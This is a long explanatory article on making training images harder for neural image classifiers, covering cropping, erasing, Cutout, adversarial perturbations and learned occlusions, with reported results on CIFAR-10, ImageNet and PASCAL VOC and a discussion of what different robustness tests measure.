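# Cropped, Erased and Adversarially Perturbed Images as Hard Training Examples

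## Hard training examples and how their effect is tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled pictures. Researchers often make the training pictures harder on purpose by cutting part of an image away, covering part of it, or adding a faint pattern computed to raise the network's error. Some of these methods bring large gains, but a method can improve results on one kind of test picture without changing them on other kinds.

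### How a classifier learns

A digital picture is an array of numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three if it is in colour. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of arithmetic, governed by adjustable numbers known as parameters, and ends with a probability for each possible label. Suppose the correct label gets the probability q. The usual measure of error on that picture, the cross-entropy loss, is

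loss = −log q

With the natural logarithm, q = 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and q = 0.01 gives 4.6.

Training lowers the average loss in small steps. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss would change if each parameter grew slightly. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the average loss on a small random batch of pictures, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers that loss. An epoch is one pass through all the training pictures.

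A picture's loss also governs how much the network learns from it. The network computes a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities. If q is the probability it gives the correct label, the slope of the loss with respect to that label's score is q − 1. This slope is −0.01 at q = 0.99 and −0.99 at q = 0.01, which is about a hundred times steeper. Late in training, the network already labels many pictures confidently, and those pictures change its parameters very little. This is the basic argument for supplying harder ones.

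Training on hard examples is meant to lower error on pictures outside the training set. As Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, error on a held-out test set is used to estimate error on all future pictures from the same source. A network with enough parameters can overfit by memorising accidental details of its training pictures. Its training loss then keeps falling while its test error stalls or rises.

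Data augmentation, a common remedy, means training on altered copies of the training pictures, usually with the labels unchanged. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard practice, in which the program makes a new alteration each time it uses a picture, so the network can train on many versions of one photograph. Copies with a blank square pasted over them raise accuracy on some datasets, even though they look like nothing in the test set. Resemblance to real new pictures, the explanation early users assumed, therefore cannot be the whole reason augmentation works.

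Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale scans of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as "frog" and "ship". According to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), only MNIST was more common in papers at the main machine learning conference of 2017. ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and each picture has roughly a hundred times as many pixels as one in CIFAR-10.

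### What makes an example hard

A hard example is a training input on which the current model has high loss and whose label is still correct. Hardness depends on both the image and the state of the network at that point in training.

In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) give three common reasons why an image is hard. It may belong to a class with few training examples, look unlike the rest of its class, or lie close to the boundary where the network switches labels. All three depend on the data, but the third also depends on the network, since each network learns its own boundary.

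Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, measured how far two networks agree on which training pictures are hard. They continued training two pretrained networks on retinal scans and on photographs of birds, and recorded after every epoch which training pictures each network classified correctly. One was a convolutional network, which scans a picture with small filters, and the other was a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. They then ranked the pictures by how readily each network went back to misclassifying them after first getting them right. Two runs of the same design agreed on this ranking with a correlation of 0.37 to 0.59, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. Between the two designs, the correlation fell to 0.19 on the birds and 0.30 on the scans. Some pictures are therefore hard for both designs, but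 a list of hard pictures made with one network is a poor guide to which pictures are hard for another.

Even the settings of the training program can change which pictures count as hardest. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one network design on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and varied only an exponent that controls how strongly the program rescales its step for each parameter. At the lower of their two learning rates, test accuracy stayed between 77% and 79%, but the two extreme settings shared only about 22% of the pictures in the tenth with the highest final loss, where chance would give 10%. At one of those extremes, however, these pictures were hard only compared with the rest. The average training loss there was about 0.0007, so the "hardest" tenth cannot have averaged more than 0.007, which corresponds to a probability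 above 99% for the correct label.

Which pictures are hard also changes within a single training run. Among the pictures that Daga and Ramu's networks forgot at least once, a correctly classified picture had a 2% to 5% chance of being misclassified at the next epoch, and a misclassified picture had a 47% to 70% chance of being classified correctly. A fixed list of hard pictures therefore becomes outdated, and several of the methods below recompute theirs during training.

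### Finding hard examples and making them

The older approach is to search existing data for hard examples. Programs that locate objects in photographs must distinguish a few objects from many background regions, as many as 100,000 per object in early systems. *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) traces the standard solution to work on face detection in the mid-1990s. Researchers trained a detector on all the faces and a small random set of background regions, ran it on more pictures, added the regions it mistook for faces to the training set, and trained it again. This is called hard negative mining, where a "negative" is a region without the object.

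Pausing training to search for hard examples became too slow once training took hundreds of thousands of steps. Shrivastava and colleagues' method, online hard example mining, searches within each step. It takes two photographs with about 4,000 candidate regions in total, computes the loss on every region, discards near-duplicates, and updates the network using only the 128 highest-loss regions that remain. On a standard detection benchmark, this raised one network's accuracy score by 2.4 points over the earlier rule of thumb for choosing regions.

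Mining does not always help. Daga and Ramu showed fragile pictures up to 28 times as often as others and found no reliable difference from uniform sampling in any of 48 comparisons. With three runs per condition, they could have detected only gains of about four points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. The difference in task may also matter, because detection has far more easy background to skip than an ordinary set of labelled photographs.

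The other approach is to generate hard examples by altering an input. The main division is between random alterations and alterations computed against the model. Cropping and erasing are normally random. The program picks the region without using the network, so the result may be hard or easy. In *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016) made a million new MNIST digits with small random distortions and noise. Their trained networks misclassified only about 2.2% of them, which suggests that random changes are a slow way to find errors once a network is good.

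Adversarial perturbations are computed using the network itself. The calculation that gives the gradient of the loss for the parameters can also give it for the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel a small fixed distance in that direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and described training on its output as hard example mining among noisy inputs. In their control experiment on MNIST, an ordinarily trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs. Training with random noise of the same maximum size per pixel left the error at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another, while training on FGSM inputs, recomputed as the network changed, cut it to 17.9%. The effects of random changes to many pixels on the loss mostly cancel out,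 and some of these changes make an image easier to classify.

Random or semi-random generation followed by selection falls between these two. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) have a language model write unusual captions around a given label, such as a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup. They turn the captions into pictures with an image generator and use a classifier's loss to choose which picture to keep. They use the pictures for testing rather than training, but the principle is the same as in mining, applied to newly generated candidates.

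### High loss without a valid lesson

Selecting pictures by loss can pick out mislabelled ones as well as hard ones, because a wrong label also produces high loss. If someone has labelled a picture of a dog "cat", a network that correctly favours "dog" will have a high loss on it, and training more heavily on that picture teaches the network an error. Forouzesh and Thiran note that hard and mislabelled pictures both have high loss and low confidence, and are both learned late. In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems* (2021), one of the highest-loss pictures among those supposed to contain no tie clearly showed a tie that the annotators had missed.

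Loss alone cannot separate hard, correctly labelled images from mislabelled ones, but other measurements can help. Forouzesh and Thiran took a network about halfway through training and looked at the features it computes just before its final scores. By then, the features of hard, correctly labelled images had moved towards those of the others in their class, while those of mislabelled images tended to stay apart. In their experiments, distance from the class average rose with the rate of wrong labels but not with hardness.

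Generated pictures need a separate check because an alteration can remove the labelled object. Sivakumar and colleagues used an object detector to reject pictures in which it could not find that object, and asked people to judge 699 pictures independently. The human judges found that about 16% of the pictures the detector accepted did not contain the object. The method then keeps the candidate with the highest loss, so its final set may well have a larger share of pictures without the object.

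Ambiguous pictures are a separate difficulty because more than one label fits them. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) distinguishes them from pictures that plainly look like some other class by how many layers a picture passes through before the network's prediction settles. Most datasets give both kinds a single label. According to *Learning from Ambiguous Data with Hard Labels* (2025), training on such labels leads to overconfident predictions. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), the prediction for one picture with an ill-fitting label first moved towards the answer that similar pictures supported, then back towards its given label. A blurred digit that could be a 4 or a 9 has high loss under either label, and more training cannot supply the missing information.

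### Four tests of what training achieved

A network trained on hard examples can be tested in four ways. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures it classifies correctly. Same-perturbation robustness is its accuracy on test pictures altered in the way used during training. These two measures can differ widely. In *VanillaBench* (2026), networks built to resist small computed changes to CIFAR-10 pictures classified 82% to 94% of unmodified test pictures correctly, but only 27% to 64% under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that may change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255.

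Unseen-perturbation robustness is a network's accuracy on test images altered in ways the network was not trained on. *Generalist++* (2025) tests this by training networks on computed perturbations, then measuring their accuracy on CIFAR-10 images degraded by changes such as blur and simulated weather at the highest severity. Ordinary adversarial training, which recomputes perturbations against the network at each step, reached 75.20%, and the paper's proposed method reached 77.76%.

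The fourth test is natural shift, a difference between training and test data that comes from how they were collected, not from artificial alteration. Recht and colleagues produced such a shift unintentionally when they rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets from the same sources, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Every network did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Overuse of the old test sets is unlikely to have caused the drop, since the ranking of the networks hardly changed. The new pictures seem to have been slightly harder, and choosing only the easiest candidates brought ImageNet scores back almost exactly to their original level.

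Robustness to artificial changes does not always carry over to natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and found little or no transfer in many cases. Newer evidence is mixed. On the caption-based pictures of Sivakumar and colleagues, networks trained to resist computed perturbations or larger shifts did no better than a network with standard training. However, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested programs that label every pixel of a street scene and found a correlation of 0.759 between average scores under simulated corruptions and in real bad weather or darkness. The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and just 0.270 between simulated brightness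 changes and real night scenes. Such correlations indicate which programs cope better overall, but do not establish that training on simulated fog would help in real fog.

### What "more robust" leaves open

In a hypothetical comparison, two networks have the same design, but one is trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and the other on pictures with a particular computed perturbation.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training on perturbed pictures |
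|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| Same-perturbation robustness | 10% | 70% |
| Unseen-perturbation robustness (blur) | 70% | 70% |
| Natural shift (newly collected photographs) | 86% | 86% |

The second network is far more robust to the perturbation it trained on, but no more robust to blur or a new batch of photographs. Saying that it "generalises better" is no clearer than calling it "more robust". The test pictures in the second row were absent from training, so the 60-point gain does show better generalisation to new pictures, but only to those altered in the same way as the training pictures. An average over the four rows would rise from 65% to 80% and hide that three of them had not changed.

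The usual terms do little to prevent the confusion. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on the robustness requirements of the European Union's AI Act, uses the common division between adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate manipulation, and natural robustness, which covers both visual noise and changes in the data source. Natural robustness therefore combines the last two rows of the table.

A claim about a single test can be ambiguous too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy on the shifted pictures, and the first loses less. To separate the two effects they define effective robustness:

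effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test set − accuracy expected from the clean score

The expected value comes from a line fitted to many ordinarily trained models. For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on their new test set was about 1.69 times the original accuracy minus 72.7 percentage points. A network with 94% clean accuracy should therefore score about 86% on the new photographs. Both networks in the table do, so their effective robustness to natural shift is roughly zero.

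## How cropping and erasing make images harder

Cropping and erasing both hide part of a training picture and keep its label. If a network recognises dogs mainly by their heads, a picture of a dog with the head missing will have a high loss, and the network can lower that loss only by using the legs, the tail or the fur.

### Pad-and-crop and random resized crop

Cropping can mean either of two procedures, which remove very different amounts of the image. For small images such as those in CIFAR-10, the usual procedure is pad-and-crop, described in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017). It adds four pixels of zeros to each side of the 32-by-32 image, making it 40 by 40, then cuts out a 32-by-32 window at a random position and mirrors it left to right with probability one half.

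The window has 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions. The central one returns the original picture, while each corner position cuts off four rows and four columns, or 23% of the picture. The average loss is about 13%, all of it at the edges. Pad-and-crop therefore rarely hides much of an object near the middle. It mainly shifts the object by a few pixels, which stops the network from relying on exact positions.

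Larger photographs usually go through random resized crop, also known as Inception crop after the network that introduced it. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, calls it the de facto standard for training image networks. In the programming library PyTorch, it works as follows:

1. Draw the area of the crop at random between a lower limit, often 8% of the photograph, and the whole photograph.
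2. Draw the aspect ratio, here width divided by height, between 3/4 and 4/3. The draw is uniform on a logarithmic scale, which makes wide and tall shapes equally likely.
3. Set the width to √(area × ratio) and the height to √(area ÷ ratio).
4. If this rectangle fits inside the photograph, place it at random. If it does not, draw again, and after ten failures take a crop from the centre.
5. Stretch the crop to a fixed size, typically 224 by 224 pixels.

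If a photograph is 400 pixels wide and 300 high, a crop with an area share of 0.25 and a ratio of 4/3 has 30,000 pixels and measures 200 by 150. Stretching the crop to 224 by 224 enlarges its width 1.12 times and its height 1.49 times, so its contents look taller and thinner. The network must classify the object from a magnified, distorted quarter of the scene. At the 8% limit, the crop would measure only about 113 by 85 pixels and might miss the object altogether, making the label wrong.

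The best lower limit on crop size depends on how long training lasts. Chou trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet with different limits and training lengths. After 30 epochs, networks trained with a limit of 25% reached 69.67% accuracy, against 67.08% with a limit of 2.5%. After 300 epochs, the 2.5% limit did better, with 79.80% against 78.86%. Very small crops seem to slow early learning and to improve accuracy only when the network sees the same photographs many times, which is also when it risks memorising them.

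Chou's experiments also suggest that a small minority of crops determines how strong the method is. One scheme had a lower limit of 5% but drew small crops less often than ordinary cropping does, so 5.3% of its crops covered less than about 27% of the photograph. Ordinary cropping produces the same share of crops below that size when its lower limit is about 23%. At every training length, the first scheme's accuracy fell between those of ordinary cropping with limits of 20% and 25%, as one would expect if the smallest twentieth of the crops determined accuracy.

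Because of this sensitivity, a small difference between two standard libraries can affect accuracy. TensorFlow, another common library, draws the height of the crop uniformly instead of its area, which produces more small crops than the method's original description implies. Two papers can therefore report the same crop settings but train on images of different difficulty. With a 5% limit and 30 epochs, networks reached 65.55% accuracy with TensorFlow's version and 67.35% with PyTorch's. After 300 epochs, the two were nearly equal, at 79.75% and 79.73%.

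On CIFAR-10, small crops hurt accuracy even in long training. *CropMix* (Han, Petersson and colleagues, 2022) trained seven network designs for 300 epochs with random resized crop. Average test error was 5.19% when crops had to cover at least 75% of the image, 5.28% when the minimum was 25%, and 5.69% when it was 1%. One per cent of a 32-by-32 image is about ten pixels, too few to identify the object.

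### Random Erasing and Cutout

Random Erasing overwrites a rectangle inside a picture and leaves the picture's frame unchanged. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, with four settings. The erasing probability, normally 0.5, is the chance that the program alters a given picture. The area range is the share of the picture the rectangle may cover, 2% to 40% in their classification experiments. The aspect-ratio range, measured as height divided by width, is 0.3 to about 3.33. The fill value replaces the erased pixels and is by default a separate random value for each one.

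Suppose the program has decided to alter a 32-by-32 picture and has drawn an area share of 0.2 and an aspect ratio of 0.5. The picture has 1,024 pixels, so the patch should cover 204.8 of them:

height = √(204.8 × 0.5) ≈ 10.1

width = √(204.8 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 20.2

The patch is therefore about 10 pixels high and 20 wide. The program then picks a random point in the picture for the patch's upper left corner. The patch fits only if this corner lies in roughly the first 12 columns and the first 22 rows, which happens about one time in four. If it doesn't fit, the program draws a new area, shape and position.

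That last rule makes the method milder than its settings suggest, because large patches fail to fit much more often than small ones. The average patch works out to about 14% of the picture, while the middle of the area range is 21%. About three quarters of the patches are taller than they are wide, because the program draws the ratio itself and not its logarithm.

Cutout, which DeVries and Taylor published in the same year, is simpler. It covers part of every training picture with a fixed-size square of zeros, 16 by 16 pixels for CIFAR-10. DeVries and Taylor advise first shifting the pixel values so that their average is zero, which makes the square an average colour instead of black. The square's centre can fall anywhere in the picture, so part of the square may hang over the edge. On CIFAR-10, the square covers from about 6% of the picture (when centred on a corner) to 25%, and about 19%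 on average.

DeVries and Taylor found that letting the square extend past the picture's edge was critical to good results. Keeping it fully inside worked about as well only when they left half the pictures unaltered. They reasoned that the network needs some examples with most of the picture visible. Random Erasing supplies these through its probability setting. They also found that the square's size mattered more than its shape. As the square grew, accuracy rose to a peak and then fell below that of training without Cutout. The best square for CIFAR-100, which has finer classes, was only 8 by 8 pixels. They suggested that telling a maple from an oak depends more on small details and less on the surroundings.

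Two other methods alter pixels scattered across the image. Dropout normally sets random values inside a network to zero during training. Applied to pixels, it blanks each one independently with a fixed probability. Pixel noise also chooses pixels independently, but gives each one a random value. Both methods can alter as many pixels as Cutout or Random Erasing without completely hiding any region.

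### The 2017 experiments on CIFAR-10

Zhong and colleagues tested every combination of mirroring, pad-and-crop and Random Erasing on CIFAR-10. They used a version of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and averaged five runs of each combination. Test error on unmodified pictures was as follows:

| Other alterations | Error without erasing | Error with erasing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.31% | 10.13% |
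| Mirroring | 8.30% | 7.19% |
| Cropping | 6.33% | 5.21% |
| Mirroring and cropping | 5.17% | 4.31% |

Erasing lowered the error by about one percentage point in every row, so it added something that mirroring and cropping did not. Cropping alone cut the error by 5 points. Most of that gain probably comes from shifting the picture's position rather than hiding content, since pad-and-crop removes so little of a picture. Cropping is therefore weak evidence that harder images help because they are harder. Erasing is better evidence because it moves nothing, so its gain must come from the covered region.

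The exact settings mattered little. When Zhong and colleagues varied the erasing probability and the largest allowed area between 0.2 and 0.8, the error averaged 4.48%, well below the 5.17% without erasing. Filling the patch with the average colour of ImageNet gave 4.35%, nearly the same as random values. Black patches gave 4.62% and white ones 4.85%. Cutout, which fills a fixed-size square with a constant value, did as well as Random Erasing on a larger network, WRN-28-10. Both methods had a reported error of 3.08%, down from 3.87% without Cutout and 3.80% without Random Erasing.

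The gains were smaller and less certain on ImageNet. Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in the published version of their paper, reported that Random Erasing cut the error of ResNet-50 from 23.39% to 22.75%, and the errors of a smaller and a larger ResNet by 0.33 and 0.55 points. They did not report how much results varied between runs. Ghiasi, Lin and Le (2018), in *DropBlock*, found almost no gain from Cutout on ResNet-50, with accuracy of 76.51% without it and 76.52% with it over three runs. The two methods differ in patch size and fill, and the training setups also differed, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear.

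### Why one patch works and scattered pixels do not

To test whether any corruption of the same amount would help as much as erasing a patch, Zhong and colleagues applied pixel noise to half the training images instead. Replacing 40% of the pixels raised test error from 5.17% to 6.52%, while Random Erasing lowered it to 4.31%.

They say about the same number of pixels is altered in both cases, but 40% is the largest patch Random Erasing can draw, nearly three times its average. Their milder settings are a fairer comparison. Replacing 10% of the pixels gave an error of 6.13%, replacing 20% gave 6.25%, and replacing even 1%, about ten pixels per picture, gave 5.38%. Blanking 10% of the pixels by dropout also raised the error, to 6.38%. The result therefore holds for any reasonable matching of pixel counts, and the arrangement of the altered pixels matters more than their number.

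DeVries and Taylor explain that removing scattered pixels has little effect because neighbouring pixels are similar. If one pixel of a dog's ear is missing, the pixels around it have nearly the same colour, so the network can still detect the ear. A patch over the whole ear hides all of it, so the network has to use other parts of the dog or the scene around it to label the picture correctly.

This explains why scattered changes bring no gain, but they also do harm, probably because they spoil fine detail everywhere. ResNets find edges and textures largely with 3-by-3-pixel filters. If noise replaces 20% of the pixels independently, only 0.8⁹, or about 13%, of a filter's positions are free of it. A 10-by-20 patch alters the same share of the picture but leaves at least 70% of those positions untouched. Erasing a patch thus removes whole parts while leaving most of the picture similar to the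 test images. The noise control cannot separate these two advantages, because a single patch has both.

Ghiasi and colleagues removed information inside the network rather than from the image, which avoids adding noise to the pixels. A convolutional network turns a picture into grids of numbers called feature maps, each showing where a pattern occurs. Their method, DropBlock, sets square blocks of these maps to zero during training. Ordinary dropout, which zeroes scattered values, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.51% to 76.80%, while DropBlock with seven-by-seven blocks raised it to 78.13%.

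They then tested the trained networks with parts of the feature maps missing. Networks trained with whole blocks removed, which is the harder kind of removal, also handled scattered gaps, but networks trained with scattered gaps lost accuracy faster when whole blocks were missing.

### The occlusion test

Zhong and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on partly covered pictures. With half of each picture covered, the network trained without erasing misclassified 75.04% of them, and the one trained with erasing misclassified 56.36%. Random guessing among the ten classes would misclassify 90%. The gap between the two networks was almost 19 percentage points, compared with less than one point on unmodified pictures.

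Like the training patches, the test patches were rectangles at random positions, with the same range of aspect ratios and the same random fill. The only difference was that test patches could be larger, while training patches covered at most 40% of a picture. The test therefore measures same-perturbation robustness at a modestly higher severity. It gives good evidence that the network learned to work around rectangles of random pixels. The experiment did not include real objects such as a branch, a hand or a parked car, whose edges and textures the network might mistake for part of the object being classified.

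Their experiments on recognising the same pedestrian in footage from different cameras come closer to ordinary occlusion. On one of these datasets, erasing raised the share of correct first matches from 49.86% to 58.14%. But the score covers all the pictures, and Zhong and colleagues attribute much of the gain to reduced overfitting, because the dataset has few pictures per person. The score therefore does not show how much better the network became at recognising people who were partly hidden.

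### Occlusions chosen to hurt the model

A random patch often covers something unimportant, so several researchers have tried to make harder examples by covering the region that the network most depends on. DeVries and Taylor first recorded which parts of each image activated the network most strongly and covered those parts in the next epoch, often hiding heads, legs or wheels. Random squares of a fixed size worked just as well, so they dropped the targeting, and the random version became Cutout.

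Wang, Shrivastava and Gupta (2017), in *A-Fast-RCNN*, trained a second network to choose what to hide. Their starting point was Fast R-CNN, a program that locates objects by examining many candidate regions of a photograph. For each region it computes a small grid of features, six cells by six in one version, and uses them to name the object. The second network, the adversary, takes the same grid and predicts which cells the detector can least afford to lose. Its loss is the negative of the detector's classification loss:

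adversary's loss = −(detector's loss on the altered features)

Whatever makes the object harder to recognise is therefore good for the adversary. The training has several stages:

1. The detector trains alone for 10,000 steps.
2. For each object, the program slides a window one third as wide and one third as high as the grid across the features, blanks the cells under it, and records the detector's loss. The position with the highest loss becomes the correct answer for that object.
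3. The adversary trains for another 10,000 steps to predict these positions, while the detector stays fixed.
4. The two networks then train together. The adversary scores every cell, and the program blanks a third of the cells, drawn at random from the higher-scoring half. The detector learns from the altered features with the original labels, and the adversary learns from those masks that lowered the detector's scores most.

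Because the program blanks features instead of pixels, it doesn't have to draw realistic obstacles. The random draw in the last stage keeps the masks varied. Wang and colleagues also left one of the two photographs in each batch unaltered to stop the detector from overfitting to altered features.

The researchers tested the method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. With their larger network, the method raised mAP from 69.1 to 71.0, and adding a further adversary that slightly rotated the features brought it to 71.4. The score for potted plants rose from 28.4 to 37.4, but the score for boats fell from 59.9 to 57.0.

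Random Erasing did about as well as the learned occlusions on the same detector, with the same training schedule and a baseline of 69.1. Zhong and colleagues reported 70.5 when they erased patches anywhere in the photograph, 71.0 when they erased patches inside each object's bounding box, and 71.5 when they did both. The best random version scored half a point more than the learned occlusions and didn't require training a second network. Neither paper reports how much these scores vary between runs, and the difference could easily be chance. The comparison gives no evidence that learning where to block features was worth the extra work.

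Wang and colleagues' own controls support targeting more strongly. On a smaller network with a baseline of 57.0, blanking an equal number of feature values at random gave 57.3, searching for the most damaging window at every step gave 57.7, and a fixed, pretrained adversary gave 57.5. Only the adversary that kept learning alongside the detector reached 58.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary must keep up with the detector's changing weaknesses, which agrees with Daga and Ramu's finding that the set of hard pictures changes within a single run.

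These results are compatible if the random control was weak. If it blanked scattered cells, as its name "random dropout" suggests, neighbouring cells would have kept much of the missing information. Random Erasing instead covers whole rectangles in the photograph. The adversary may then have outperformed random dropout partly because it hid connected parts of the object, which a random rectangle also does.

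Generated occlusions also had no consistent advantage over mined examples. Wang and colleagues' method scored 71.4 on PASCAL VOC 2007, compared with 69.9 for Shrivastava and colleagues' method of training on the highest-loss regions. On the 2012 edition, Shrivastava's method scored higher, at 69.8 to 69.0. Training with the adversary could also introduce errors. After the adversary hid the wheels of bicycles during training, the detector labelled a wheelchair as a bicycle.

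Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *AdvMask*, brought targeting back to ordinary image classification. They first train a classifier in the normal way, then search each picture for a small set of pixels where slight changes make the classifier mislabel it. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8 steps out of 255 per pixel, the search altered about 10% of the picture's values and always succeeded. The changes are used only to find sensitive points. While a new network trains, the program covers squares centred on some of these points in the unaltered pictures. For CIFAR-10 the squares are 2 to 15 pixels wide, cover 20% to 40% of the picture in total and overlap very little.

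With ResNet-18, AdvMask reached 96.44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 96.01% for Cutout, 95.69% for Random Erasing and 95.28% for basic cropping and mirroring. Yang and colleagues took the last three figures from earlier papers. The comparison exaggerates AdvMask's lead over Random Erasing, because the 95.69% is Zhong and colleagues' result, which started from a lower baseline of 94.83%. Over their own baselines, Random Erasing gained 0.86 points, Cutout 0.73 and AdvMask 1.16. AdvMask's figure is also the best of several runs, while the Cutout and Random Erasing papers report averages.

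GridMask is a more informative comparison for AdvMask because it covers a regular grid of squares without using the network. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GridMask scored 96.38% on ResNet-18, only 0.06 points below AdvMask, and beat it on WRN-28-10, with 97.23% against 97.02%. Covering several separate squares may therefore work better than covering one, regardless of where they are.

Two controls test the choice of location more directly. In one, Yang and colleagues centred the squares on random points instead of sensitive ones, which lowered accuracy from 96.23% to 95.66% for ResNet-18 and from 96.69% to 95.61% for ResNet-50. This is the paper's best evidence for targeting sensitive points, but the size of the effect is hard to judge because the ResNet-50 baseline is 94.12% in this comparison and 95.66% in the main one. In the other control, they covered only the sensitive pixels, without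 squares around them. ResNet-18's accuracy then fell to 92.96%, more than two points below basic training, whereas covering squares around the sensitive pixels had improved it.

### Cropping and erasing in current training

Random cropping remains standard in 2026. *InstructMixup* (2026) uses mirroring and pad-and-crop with four pixels of padding for CIFAR-100. For ImageNet, recipes for both convolutional networks and vision transformers use random resized crop. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026), for example, lists it first in what it calls a standard strategy for vision transformers.

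Cropping is even more central to self-supervised training, in which a network learns from pictures without labels. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) describes random resized crop as standard in many such methods. One of them, DINOv3, trains vision transformers. According to *Growing to See* (2026), it takes two large crops from each picture, covering 32% to 100% of the area, and eight small ones, covering 5% to 32%. One copy of the network, the teacher, processes only the large crops, while another, the student, processes all ten and learns to match the teacher's output. The student may therefore have to predict from as little as 5% of a picture what the teacher computed from a much larger part.

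Random Erasing is common but optional. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) and *The Shape of Events* (2026) use it with a probability of 0.25, and *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses it with a probability of 0.1. All three are well below the 0.5 used in 2017, perhaps because current recipes combine erasing with several other alterations. *TreemapMix* (2026) includes it in every ImageNet recipe except one that switches off all alterations of single pictures. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists eight recipes from timm, a popular library of image networks, and five of them use Random Erasing.

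Other training recipes omit erasing, including those in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* and *Tracing distinguishability through transformer processing with stochastic LayerNorm* (2026). The second paper continues the training of an existing network and also raises the lower limit for crops to 40% to avoid extreme ones. These papers are not a survey, and the recipes that use erasing combine it with other alterations, so its continued use is weak evidence that erasing alone still improves accuracy.

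*The Shape of Events* keeps random resized crop but removes Random Erasing when it trains networks to resist computed perturbations. It removes erasing to avoid interference with the perturbations, which projected gradient descent (PGD) computes in several small steps.

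## When cropping or erasing makes the label wrong

Cropping and erasing both rely on the label still being correct after part of the picture is removed. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, call an alteration label-preserving when this holds. Ordinary training includes no check for this, so a crop from a photograph of a dog gets the label "dog" with probability 1, whether it shows the whole animal or a piece of lawn.

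The risk of a wrong label depends partly on how much of the picture is removed. Pad-and-crop removes at most 23% of a CIFAR picture and Random Erasing normally at most 40%, but a random resized crop can remove 92% of a photograph. Zhong and colleagues note that erasing keeps the overall structure of an object, while cropping may cut off its corners. But Krothapalli and Abbott (2020) note in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* that a patch can completely cover a small object.

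### Hard and unanswerable pictures

Training on a hard image can help a model label new images because the hard image still shows enough to determine its label, whereas an unanswerable image fits several labels equally well.

Suppose two equally common bird species differ only in a white bar on the wing, and a patch covers the wing. The best prediction is 50% for each species, so the average loss on new pictures of this kind cannot fall below log 2, or about 0.69. On the training pictures, the network can get below that only by memorising irrelevant details, such as the branch a bird is sitting on. If patches hide the wing equally often in both species, the harm may be small, because the network can learn to predict 50% for each species when the wing is hidden and still use the bar when it is visible.

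A crop that holds only background is worse, because it teaches the network a false association. Krothapalli and Abbott give the example of a dog park with no dog. If the label is "dog", the network can lower its loss by treating the park as evidence of a dog. To measure reliance on context, they painted over the objects in ImageNet's validation pictures with the average colour. A normally trained ResNet-50 still classified 6.3% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% by chance, and its average confidence was about 30%. Cropping may not be the main cause, since whole photographs also associate dogs with parks. The painted rectangles also reveal the object's size and shape.

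A crop can also remove the labelled object and still have a low loss, so a low loss doesn't prove that the label still fits. For example, if a crop of a photograph labelled "academic gown" shows only the mortarboard, a model can still predict the label because gowns and mortarboards usually appear together. That prediction would be wrong for a photograph of a mortarboard alone, because ImageNet has a separate class for mortarboards.

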